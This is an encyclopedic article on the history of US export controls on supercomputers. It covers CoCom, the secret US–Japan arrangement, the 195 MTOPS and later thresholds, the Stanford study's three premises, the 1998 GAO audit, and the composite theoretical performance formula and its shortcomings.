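# US export controls on supercomputers: limiting computing power by performance threshold and by user

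## What the controls were and how a supercomputer came to be defined by speed

US export controls on supercomputers limit which foreign buyers may obtain the most powerful American computers, and on what terms. The United States has restricted computer sales since the early Cold War, at first to hold back the Soviet military and later also to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. For most of the 1990s, the controls relied on a single measure, a machine's theoretical speed. Exporters needed special permission to sell machines above a threshold speed, and buyers often had to accept supervision. The government has also tried to restrict sales to particular buyers and for particular uses, and in 2015 it began listing Chinese supercomputing centers by name.

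Computers are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A weather service can use the same model of computer that helps design a warhead. Governments usually require an export license for such goods, which is permission for a particular sale or transfer abroad. Officials can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002.

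### Why the West controlled computers

Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces peacetime licensing to the shortages after the Second World War, when the United States kept wartime restrictions largely to conserve food and raw materials. The Cold War changed the motive. By late 1948 the United States was requiring licenses for exports to the Soviet bloc, and the Export Control Act of 1949 made national security one of the stated purposes of export controls. The act also left the executive branch almost free to decide what to control, with little public comment and almost no judicial review. That freedom helps explain how officials in the 1980s could run a supercomputer policy for years without publishing it.

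An embargo by the United States alone risked sending Soviet buyers to European sellers, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and kept a common list of goods to deny to the Communist bloc. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991) gives its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Each member enforced the list through its own laws, and the United States also controlled many items that were not on it. In the early 1950s, NATO had decided to rely on better weapons rather than match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this choice committed the alliance to denying the bloc its technology, since a lead in quality is worth little once the opponent can buy the same equipment.

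Fast computers mattered to several of the most secret parts of that contest. In the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers since declassified in part, William Schneider, an under secretary of state, listed nuclear weapons design and testing, antisubmarine warfare and the Reagan administration's planned missile defense. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce Department funded, records that President George H. W. Bush later told Congress that codebreaking was another reason fast computers mattered. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that simulations of a nuclear explosion depend on data from real tests, which few countries have. A country with such data can use a fast computer to run fewer tests, or none, and so hide its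 progress, but a country without the data cannot do this with computing power alone.

For a time the Soviet Union could not build an equivalent. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* predicted that it would not have a supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one was delivered.

### Specification, buyer and use

A government that wants to keep computing power from a rival can base its rule on the machine's specifications, such as its speed or memory size. An official can apply such a rule from the manufacturer's data sheet, without knowing anything about the customer. A rule about buyers takes more work to apply, because someone has to find out whether an institute in Moscow is a civilian laboratory or a supplier to the military. A rule about use allows the sale but restricts what the owner may run on the machine, so someone has to monitor it after delivery.

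American policy combined performance thresholds with checks on users from early on. In the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), President Nixon raised the limit for computers that Communist countries could buy under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. This limit applied to the "processing data rate", a rough measure of how many bits a processor handles each second. Above it, officials were to review each sale individually and approve only peaceful applications. A week earlier, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), Nixon had kept the requirement that exporters report who would operate a controlled item and for what purpose, and had extended it to China. Officials thus decided sales above the limit based on what they knew about the buyer and the intended use.

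The rules could bar the sale of even a slow computer because of who was buying it. William Archey, a senior Commerce official, said in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) that CoCom's rules forbade sales to any customer who was not purely civilian, including sales that a member government could approve without consulting the others. He said that in several such cases in the previous year, the United States had shown another member that the supposedly civilian customer was military.

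### The search for a technical definition

The idea of using speed goes back at least to a CoCom meeting on 8 December 1959, which COCOM's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) reports. The American delegate wanted a broad embargo on electronic computers. American firms had built over 4,000 digital computers, and about two thirds of them by value served military purposes. The Soviet Union had built only 400 and faced similar military problems, so the delegate argued that it must be using most of them for its armed forces. The delegate inferred this from American practice, without a direct count of Soviet machines.

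The British delegate rejected the proposal because it would embargo business computers, and quoted a British technical mission that had found Soviet engineers automating steelworks and gas pipelines. The French delegate asked why the committee should embargo equipment less advanced than what the Soviets already had. The West German delegate observed that the Americans and the British had reached opposite conclusions from the same facts, and asked for a precise definition that would let officials recognize at once what was under embargo. The delegate suggested that "operating speed" might provide one. The committee kept its old definition for the time being, although the members agreed that it was unsatisfactory.

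The German suggestion was practical because governments could agree on how fast a computer was even if they disagreed about what Soviet engineers did with computers. They would still have to argue over where to set the threshold, but once they had set it, a customs office could apply it without restarting the debate.

Over the next fifteen years, American policy began to use numerical measures. In *Redefinition of Advanced Computers*, Kissinger (1971) told the State and Defense Departments in April 1971 that France would have to give special assurances only for computers with a "maximum theoretical bus rate" above 200 million bits per second, a measure of how quickly data could move inside the machine. He also asked for a review of whether the government needed new criteria for measuring advanced computers. By 1974, as Nixon's decision shows, the government was using the processing data rate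 to control sales to Communist countries.

Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a Communist country needed approval. The personal computer made that unworkable, because manufacturers in many countries were selling millions of small machines through more channels than any agency could follow. In July 1984 the CoCom members agreed to release the simplest models because firms across the world already made and sold such products. The Commerce Department put the change into effect on 1 January 1985. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.* (Lachica, 1985) reported that the release covered computers with a data rate below 2 million bits per second and a memory of no more than 1.15 million bits, including the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80.

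Goodman and colleagues say the IBM PC XT became freely exportable that month, but newspapers of the time contradict them. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) listed the PC XT and the Macintosh as still controlled. Three years later, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reported that CoCom had agreed to lift controls on some less sophisticated computers, and gave the PC XT as an example of what the United States was by then willing to let the Soviets have. The newspapers are probably right, which would make the first release narrow.

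The 1985 rules also exempted faster computers if they were "embedded" in another product, and treated "ruggedized" machines, those built for rough conditions, more strictly. Dan Hoydysh of the Commerce Department told Mann that such concepts had "definitions in words, not in numbers" and left much more to interpretation than the previous rules had. On one reading of "embedded", he said, the exemption would cover nothing that industry actually built. Numerical limits could also cause disputes. Exporting mainframes rated above 48 million bits per second required the consent of every CoCom member. Defense officials called this a "red line", while Commerce officials insisted that CoCom had rejected any such line and that the figure merely triggered closer scrutiny.

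### The secret arrangement with Japan

There was no published performance threshold for the most powerful computers. A CIA briefing defined supercomputers as the fastest and most powerful scientific computing systems available, which was little help to a licensing officer judging a particular model. This vagueness did little harm while American companies were the only suppliers, because the Commerce Department could deal with each of them directly. In the early 1980s, Japanese companies began to sell competing machines.

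On 16 March 1984, according to the State Department papers, senior officials from several agencies decided to seek an agreement with Japan, and the two governments reached one that year. As Goodman and colleagues describe it, the governments coordinated exports of a specific list of the ten or so fastest computers. A new model came under the controls when it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the kind of arithmetic that scientific programs mostly use) per second. The United States issued no written regulations. Commerce officials informally told the few manufacturers which machines counted and what security conditions a given sale would carry.

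The arrangement also restricted who could use the machines. American officials thought it was pointless to keep a supercomputer out of the Soviet Union if Soviet scientists could run their programs on one in another country. Japan therefore agreed to include a "no access" clause in its foreign sales that barred nationals of countries under CoCom embargo, including China, from using the exported computer. By August 1985 West Germany had joined the regime, whose existence the United States still treated as classified.

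The clause was awkward for the American negotiators because the United States had no such rule at home. Scientists from the embargoed countries had spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, which some officials contended was more than enough time for significant military work. Schneider proposed a domestic rule, starting with government-owned computers. Most agencies at the meeting of 12 August 1985 agreed to strictly ban these scientists from using those computers. The Energy Department and the White House science office reserved judgment, saying that nobody had shown them there was a threat. The group sent a team to consult the universities before deciding on university computers.

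Control by name was feasible because there were few enough supercomputers for two governments and a handful of companies to keep track of every one. The State Department counted 109 supercomputers of American origin worldwide outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States.

### From a list of names to 195 MTOPS

Manufacturers disliked the list mainly because they could not see the rules behind it. Goodman and colleagues report complaints that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that American officials did not hold Japanese companies to the same standard. A company could not be sure how the government would treat a new model and, because the terms were secret, could not check what its competitors had to do. In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer.

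In December 1988 the department proposed defining a supercomputer as any machine with a theoretical peak of at least 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, which had first gone on sale in the mid-1970s. Companies objected that the threshold was too low. In January 1990 the department instead proposed three levels, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with the required safeguards depending mainly on the country of destination, and promised to review the figures every year.

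As the controls on ordinary computers loosened, the threshold for supercomputers became more important. *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (Reppert, 1988) reported that in December 1988 a scientific advisory panel judged many of the curbs virtually unenforceable and urged the government to concentrate on supercomputers and the most advanced manufacturing processes. The Commerce Department then allowed companies to sell the Soviet bloc desktop computers ten times as powerful as those already permitted. According to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*, the decision divided the administration. The department argued that producers in Taiwan and Singapore were already selling fairly advanced models to the bloc.

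The unit of measurement was also a problem. The processing data rate dated from an era of single processors, and *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) showed that it could rate a weaker parallel computer above a stronger one. The example came from the 1987 rules for sales to China, which the government had revised by February 1989. One way to qualify for a license under the 1987 rules was to stay below 100 million bits per second. A machine with sixteen processors, each rated at 88 million and each with its own memory, could pass because the rules counted every processor separately. A weaker machine, with two of the same processors sharing one memory, failed because the rules added their ratings together.

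In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS is roughly one Mflops, but CTP also counts other kinds of arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles, so it could rate a desktop computer and a Cray on the same scale. The computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the measure before the Commerce Department had added it to its rules. In *If you like pointless exercises*, he wrote that the figure "has no physical significance" and that no machine could ever deliver the performance it implied. He wanted the department to use standard test programs that matched the uses it feared, such as weapons calculations or codebreaking. He also warned that the department was now concerned with machines of 200 to 1,500 MTOPS, close to the range of powerful workstations. Unlike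 a list of ten named machines, a performance threshold could cover workstations by accident.

By then the arrangement with Japan was in trouble for other reasons. Several European companies outside it seemed ready to start making supercomputers, and new models were appearing faster than officials could comfortably add them by name. In November 1990 President Bush called for better international coordination, and American and Japanese officials renegotiated the accord between March and June 1991. They defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS instead of identifying machines by name. Fitzwater (1991) announced the result on 7 June in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, giving the development of nuclear weapons and missiles as the main concern. The two governments would consult before each export to a country that posed a security or proliferation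 risk, and each would have 30 days to examine the other's license applications. They would also simplify sales to Western allies, which together with Japan bought most American supercomputer exports.

Using a published number addressed most of the complaints about the list. Companies could calculate in advance where a new model would fall, each government could check the other's decisions against the same formula, and a European supplier could join without negotiating over individual products. The old list had also relied on a number, the unpublished 100 Mflops trigger, so the change was smaller than it looks. Exporters seemed pleased at first, and some systems, including the Cray XMS, were no longer subject to the supercomputer controls.

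The special rules for supercomputers began at 195 MTOPS, but ordinary licensing started far lower. As late as September 1993, HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) gave the ordinary limit as 12.5 MTOPS, so a computer with less than a tenth of the speed that officially defined a supercomputer could still need a license.

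## The three premises behind a performance threshold

Governments had set thresholds such as 195 MTOPS by bargaining, without an agreed method for calculating them. In late 1993 the Clinton administration tried to persuade Japan to raise the supercomputer threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but they agreed on 1,500. Before the next talks, in 1995, a working group under the National Security Council called for a study of the arrangement. One result was *Building on the Basics*, which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart completed in about three months for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They reduced the case for the controls to three premises and showed how to use them to derive a threshold or determine that no sensible one existed.

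### What the controls assumed

The premises, slightly shortened, are these:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers. Without them, nobody can solve the problems except in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of security concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

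If the first premise is false, a rival can do everything that matters on an ordinary computer, so denying it a faster one achieves nothing. If the second is false, the rival cannot use the results. For example, a country without the factories to build an advanced fighter gains little from being able to design one. In either case, there is no reason for the controls. If only the third premise is false, there is still a reason for the controls, but they do not work because a determined buyer can get the machine another way at modest cost.

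The first premise also assumes that speed is the feature that matters most for these problems and that a single figure such as CTP can measure it. The third premise assumes that the countries in question have no source of fast computers outside the control system.

Goodman and colleagues thought that all three premises had held during the Cold War, and knew of few cases of a hostile country covertly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. By 1995 they were less confident, because manufacturers were building powerful machines out of ordinary microprocessors and a larger number of smaller threats had replaced the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the American military had found many new uses for fast computers, which gave the first premise some new support as its older support weakened.

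### From premises to a threshold

The method starts with a lower bound for the threshold. Officials identify the fastest computer they cannot control and the fastest that countries of concern already have, whether home-built or imported, excluding single machines that operate under a safeguard plan. The speed of the faster one is the lower bound. A threshold below that would waste exporters' and officials' time and money without denying anyone computing power.

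The upper bound comes from the military and intelligence applications of computers. Each application has a minimum requirement, which is the least computing power needed to perform it usefully. Officials look for the least demanding important application that requires more computing power than the lower bound. If they set the threshold above that application's requirement, they release from control the machines needed to perform it.

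Let $U$ be the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine, $F$ the speed of the fastest machine in the target countries, and $m_i$ the minimum requirement of application $i$. The lower bound is $L = \max(U, F)$, and the upper bound is the smallest $m_i$ greater than $L$. If no $m_i$ exceeds $L$, the first premise has failed and no application is left to protect. The third premise fails as $L$ approaches the speed of the fastest machine on the market, because hardly any computers are left to control.

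Officials still have to choose a threshold between the bounds. A cautious government can set it near the lower bound and control everything it can. It can also set the threshold just below the least demanding application, since the machines in between are of no special use to an enemy. Goodman and colleagues described a third approach, which also considers the market. If many customers want machines just above the lower bound and only a few applications need them, the government might give up controlling those applications to allow the sales.

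The lower bound for mid-1995 was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Western machines set it, because the computers that Russia, China and India built had fallen behind. The fastest uncontrollable models were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series, multiprocessor machines that owners could easily upgrade themselves. The estimates rested on the assumption that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when many units were in use and a second-hand market had formed. The models on sale in 1995 therefore provided a forecast of the bound for 1997. The estimates were roughly 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, with a forecast of more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

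The two-year lag was a judgment. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so the authors accepted that some models might escape control after only one year. If so, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to become obsolete during 1996.

For the upper limit, they found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000. The valid range in 1995 therefore ran from about 4,200 to 7,000. A threshold at the bottom of that range would soon be out of date. A threshold of 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up very few applications beyond those already lost at 4,000. A higher threshold would release the computing power needed to process certain radar images and track anti-ship missiles, and one above 10,000 would also release the power needed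 for military weather forecasting.

Under these forecasts, no threshold would last long. The lower bound would overtake the requirements of the first group of applications in 1997 and those of the second before 2000. New and more demanding applications might appear, so the authors did not conclude that the controls were bound to end. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

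### Why an application's minimum falls

The bounds also converge because the applications' requirements fall. The minimum computing power needed to solve a problem of a given size never rises, because a computer that has solved it once can solve it again. The minimum falls as programmers find better algorithms and write more efficient system software, so that the same result takes fewer operations and less memory. Engineers obscure this decline by using faster machines to solve larger problems. They divide the air around a wing into smaller cells or simulate shorter time steps, and soon find the new machine too slow as well. The computer an engineer uses is therefore poor evidence of what the original task required.

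The minimum computing speed for a task often depends on how soon the result is needed. A codebreaker may need a machine that can recover a key within 24 hours, because a slower one would find the same key too late to be useful. Missile detection must take seconds or less. An aircraft designer can wait overnight for a result, and a longer wait mainly adds to salary costs.

The design of the F-22 fighter shows that the minimum computing power a project needs can be far below what its engineers use. The F-22's engineers had to make the aircraft both hard to detect by many kinds of radar and as agile as an air-superiority fighter, and to optimize for both at once. They used a Cray Y-MP rated at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues judged that an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS could probably have done the work, and that the Cray was just the more economical choice. By 1995 programmers had also moved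 the calculation of high-frequency radar scattering onto powerful workstations, but the low-frequency calculation still needed a large machine.

If the estimate is right, a computer just under 195 MTOPS, the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1991, would have been enough to design one of the most advanced aircraft of the decade. But the authors also wrote that nobody could design an F-22 type of aircraft without high-performance computing, because lesser equipment could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the old mainframe counts as high-performance. This uncertainty is a problem for the whole method, because the upper bound depends on such estimates. The authors made them by asking engineers for the smallest configuration that would do and looking up its CTP. Few engineers had ever had a reason to ask how little computing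 they could manage with, and the authors admitted that the answers could be subjective.

The gap between practice and need varied a good deal. These are some of the estimates in *Building on the Basics*:

| Task | Computer in use (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 design | 958 | 189 |
| One candidate design for a planned multi-service strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Infrared tracking of anti-ship missiles | 8,980 in development; about 13,000 expected on ships | 7,400 |
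| Modeling the sea bottom for underwater acoustics | up to 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | above 10,000 |

### Which applications still needed fast computers

Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the traditional reasons for the controls, but Goodman and colleagues found that neither still supported a threshold. The designers of the first atomic bombs had used mechanical calculators, and a personal computer had far more power than a country needed to repeat their work. More advanced weapons required at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from nuclear tests, but 1,500 MTOPS was already well below the lower bound. The most demanding task in codebreaking was trying every possible key, but an agency did not need a single fast computer for this because it could divide the keys among many ordinary computers working independently.

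Among programs to develop conventional weapons, more than two thirds of the applications with usable data could run on computers whose export could not be controlled, but the exceptions were serious. One submarine project used a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS to simulate how sound travels through a hull and the surrounding water. The engineers needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each, so a rival probably could not have repeated the work on uncontrolled computers.

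The best support for the first premise came from military operations, where computers had to process radar, sonar or infrared data as it arrived. Virtually all the operational applications studied needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000. Many also had to run on a ship or an aircraft, where space and electrical power were limited and vibration could break connections. A slower machine, or a roomful of linked ones, could not do these jobs. The size and toughness of a computer mattered as much as its speed, but CTP did not measure size or toughness.

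The assumption that one number could measure military usefulness also failed to account for software. In late 1990, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, their communications network could not handle the load. By the time the ground attack began in February 1991, software changes alone had made it run efficiently on the same workstations, the faster of them rated at 53.3 MTOPS. An export rule based on CTP would have treated the network the same before and after those changes.

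The first premise held in 1995, but for fewer and newer uses than those that had originally justified the controls. Goodman and colleagues were unsure whether these uses justified controls as strongly as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and antisubmarine warfare had during the Cold War.

They tested the second premise much less. They gave a general table of which countries could exploit fast computers in which fields, and thought public information was enough to show that some could. They left the detailed judgment to foreign policy officials and the intelligence agencies. They also based their estimates of minimum requirements on American practice. Scientists with poor equipment sometimes write better algorithms to compensate, so a Russian or Chinese laboratory might need less computing than an American one for the same task.

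### The audit of 1998

In January 1996 the administration rewrote the controls and repeatedly cited the study to support the changes. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3, which included China, Russia and India, faced the strictest limits short of a near-total ban. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction.

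The 7,000 figure matches the top of the range that Goodman and colleagues had calculated. The 2,000 figure is less than half of their lower bound, so by their reasoning it could not stop a determined military buyer. They had allowed that a low threshold might be useful for triggering closer scrutiny of individual sales, but officials did not defend the 2,000 figure on that ground. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, says that officials could neither explain nor document how they had arrived at it.

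Senator Thad Cochran had asked for the audit after American computers reached Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes. The auditors found no empirical evidence for the Stanford study's claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had defined controllability as the ability to track and regulate a machine at a tolerable cost, but had not calculated that cost. It was also vague about quantities. Companies had told the researchers that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, a range too wide to determine whether a particular model was controllable.

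The second objection was that the study had not examined what countries of concern could do with the computers, although its terms of reference required this. It described in detail only how the United States used them. The administration had not examined the question either before it changed the rules. A former Defense Department official said the department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one.

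The authors and the administration replied at a September 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). By the auditors' account, the authors maintained that their information and theoretical approach together were enough to support their conclusion, though they did not have figures for the number of machines in use at each speed. They were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable" and conceded that they had not fully met its terms. Goodman said that the government did not collect data on foreign uses systematically enough to assess them. The auditors accepted that only the government could have supplied this data, and the study had recommended gathering better data.

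William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, made a stronger defense, arguing that the study was a prediction that the market had since confirmed. By 1998 manufacturers had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. He added that the authors had seen confidential company sales data that they could not publish.

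These sales figures support the forecast, since a few thousand machines is near the top of the range at which companies expected to lose track of them, but they do not show that rivals were getting machines the rules denied them. GAO asked the agencies for cases in which countries of concern had upgraded American computers beyond the permitted speed and received none. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such upgrades were not happening, because most of the embassy staff who inspected exported computers lacked the training to notice one.

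The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. The auditors looked for foreign availability, which the law defined as an unrestricted supply from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. They found very little above 2,000 MTOPS. American companies dominated the world market, and the few Japanese and German competitors worked under similar export rules. Cochran inferred that such computers could be widely available abroad only if the United States chose not to control them.

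Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the auditors' answer was probably right but that they had asked the wrong question. It did not matter whether a foreign industry could compete with IBM, he said, because a weapons program might need only five or ten computers, which it could buy second-hand or assemble at great expense. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering used machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He argued that Washington would have to restrict sales even to its closest allies to cut off that supply. This partly answers Cochran, since the United States could have made such computers scarce, but only with much broader controls than anyone at the hearing proposed.

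### Whether to ask about control or danger first

Harold Johnson, who presented the audit, thought the government should first establish what rivals could do with fast computers. If they could do nothing harmful, there would be no point in controlling the machines. Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered security, because studying the dangers of a product that nobody could control was "kind of an arid discussion".

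Each drew a correct conclusion from the three premises, since the policy fails if any one of them does. But Reinsch's order does not fit the study's definition of controllability. Goodman and colleagues recognized that the tolerable cost of control depends on the harm a sale might do. A government might accept the expense of tracking several thousand machines if each could greatly advance an enemy's nuclear program, but not if the gain were slight. Without an estimate of the danger, officials could say that control was difficult but not that it cost too much. Johnson asked for this comparison of cost with risk, which neither the study nor the administration had made.

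The Energy Department produced a partial estimate in June 1998, more than two years after the rules changed. As GAO summarized it, fast computers could help the Chinese nuclear program most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because their nuclear tests the month before had given them data. Russia had less to gain, and a country starting its first weapons program could manage with personal computers.

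These findings support the second premise but create a difficulty for the policy, because the computers that India and Pakistan could use were slower than those the study had classed as uncontrollable three years earlier. If the study was right, export controls could do little about the danger at those speeds. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses, all of them between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Senator Fred Thompson took the same findings as an argument against these sales.

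The Defense Department insisted that it had taken such risks into account. The auditors found that its analysis covered American uses of the computers, and that the intelligence agencies had contributed mainly a ranking of countries by their general proliferation activities. The administration was also inconsistent about the first premise. Reinsch said that computing power was not a "choke point" for weapons production, since American manufacturers had built the existing arsenal with machines below 1,000 MTOPS. The Defense Department, in its list of militarily critical technologies, described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. Both can be true, because a technology can improve weapons without being indispensable to them. But the first premise holds only if there are problems a country cannot solve adequately without the computers, and a general statement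 that they are useful does not establish that.

### The 1998 study and the count of military applications

In April 1998 Goodman's team published a follow-up discussion paper for the government's next review of the controls. It supported judging each computer by the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it, instead of its speed when it left the factory. This change would have strengthened the third premise, because an exporter could no longer have shipped a small machine without a license and left the buyer to upgrade it. The team had made little progress on the second premise. They still called the question of which countries could pursue which applications a critical issue, and the executive branch had still told them little about it.

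The sequel also identified 172 military applications that ran at or below 28,000 MTOPS, while the President's August 2000 report on the controls named only 22. The difference matters because the upper bound depends on knowing which applications a given threshold would release. Neither total measures this directly, since an application included in it may need only a few hundred MTOPS, and a rival could already run it on uncontrolled machines. To work out what a higher threshold would release, officials would have to count the applications whose minimum lay between the old limit and the new one. An incomplete list could easily leave some of them out.

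The administration held that no definite line separates the computing levels of military and civilian work. The 1995 data partly support this, because military and civilian forecasters use the same basic methods and differ mainly in the detail they require. But the 1995 method required only one important military application that uncontrolled machines could not run, even if civilian applications ran at the same speed. The administration treated the lack of a dividing line as decisive and so gave up the upper bound, which left controllability as the only basis for choosing a threshold.

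## How performance was measured: MTOPS and its successor

Goodman and colleagues stated both of their bounds in MTOPS, so any error in that rating affected the thresholds they derived from it. The rating was partly a compromise to suit export paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says such a rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, and open to government audit, and must produce a single number for each computer. Timing a machine on a test program would make the rating depend on the software, so engineers instead calculated from the design how much arithmetic the hardware could do in a second if nothing delayed it.

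### How to calculate composite theoretical performance

The formula appears in a technical note to *Category 4*, the computer section of the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The 2001 text divides a machine into "computing elements", typically the arithmetic units inside its processors, and proceeds in three steps.

The first step finds each element's rate, $R$, in millions of operations per second. If an addition takes $t_{add}$ microseconds and a multiplication takes $t_{mult}$, an element that does floating-point arithmetic has the rate

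$$R = \max\left(\frac{1}{t_{add}}, \frac{1}{t_{mult}}\right)$$

An element that handles only whole numbers normally has the rate $1/(3\,t_{add})$, so each addition counts as a third of an operation. If an element completes several identical operations in one clock cycle, the exporter divides the cycle time by the number of operations to get $t$. A unit that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two elements.

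The second step adjusts for word length, $WL$, which is the number of bits in each number the element handles:

$$TP = R \times L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}$$

$TP$ is the element's theoretical performance. The adjustment $L$ equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter calculates $TP$ for every word length the element supports and keeps the highest result.

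The third step combines the elements, starting with the fastest:

$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n$$

The coefficients are discounts, since processors working together rarely achieve the sum of their separate speeds. For elements that share memory, every $C$ is 0.75. For elements with separate memories, linked by data channels, it is 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd elements, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th, and 0.30 after that. The exporter reduces these figures further if an element's channels carry less than 20 megabytes per second in total, although fast elements among the first twelve are exempt. The exporter does not add together computers joined by a local area network.

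An imaginary processor has a 500 MHz clock and completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication in each cycle. It has no other arithmetic units. A cycle lasts 0.002 microseconds, so each operation has a rate of 500. For 64-bit operations, $L$ is 1. The processor counts as two elements of 500 MTOPS that share memory, so its CTP is 500 + 0.75 × 500 = 875 MTOPS.

A computer with four of these processors sharing one memory has eight elements. Its CTP is 500 + 7 × 0.75 × 500 = 3,125 MTOPS, while the four processors' ratings add up to 3,500. In general, the CTP of a computer with four identical chips sharing memory is $4T - 0.75a$, where $T$ is the rating of each chip and $a$ is the rating of the fastest element on a chip.

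A figure in a December 2000 GAO audit probably does not follow this rule. GAO wrote that a new 6,100-MTOPS chip was about to go on sale and that a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000 MTOPS. Under the regulation, the computer would rate 19,825 MTOPS if each chip were a single element and about 21,800 if each had two equal elements. Each chip would need about fifteen equal elements for the computer to reach 24,000, so someone probably just multiplied 6,100 by four, which gives 24,400. The difference did not affect the computer's legal status, because all these figures were below the 28,000-MTOPS limit that applied to Tier 3 countries at the time.

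The discounts matter much more for large machines. A computer with 1,000 elements of 500 MTOPS each, separate memories and fast channels has a CTP of about 176,500 MTOPS, or 35 percent of the simple sum. If the same elements were in 1,000 separate computers on an office network, the rating would be 500 MTOPS.

### What the rating left out

A computer seldom reaches its theoretical peak. Netlib's lecture slide *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes the peak as the fastest a machine can run "without software or data". A processor that can multiply two numbers in a nanosecond still has to fetch them from memory, and if memory is slow, it spends most of its time waiting. GAO reported in 2000 that MTOPS depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on the processor's clock rate. MTOPS did not account for the time taken to retrieve data from memory, the way processors were interconnected, or the speed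 of the internal bus, the wires that carry data between a computer's parts.

The formula included a term for the interconnect, but by 2001 that term was nearly useless because channels received full credit at 20 megabytes per second. The same regulation applied national security controls to equipment for linking computers only if it carried more than 1,250 megabytes per second, over sixty times as much. A machine would get the same CTP with links of either speed, although processors that constantly exchange results would work far better with the faster links.

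In December 1997 government officials, computer makers and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices to decide whether the measure was still good enough. They concluded that it still worked for a single computing element and needed only modest refinement for machines with many. But they found that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from the rating by a factor of two, because manufacturers' designs varied so much. They expected the gap to widen and advised the government to review the measure every two years.

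An error of that size was larger than the margin officials had to work with. Two years earlier, defensible thresholds had ranged from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS, a factor of only 1.7. A computer rated safely below that range could therefore outperform one rated at the top of it.

By 2000, officials from the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and computer industry representatives had told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and no longer valid for deciding which machines needed a license. The Commerce Department's technical advisers warned that the rules would treat equally capable systems differently.

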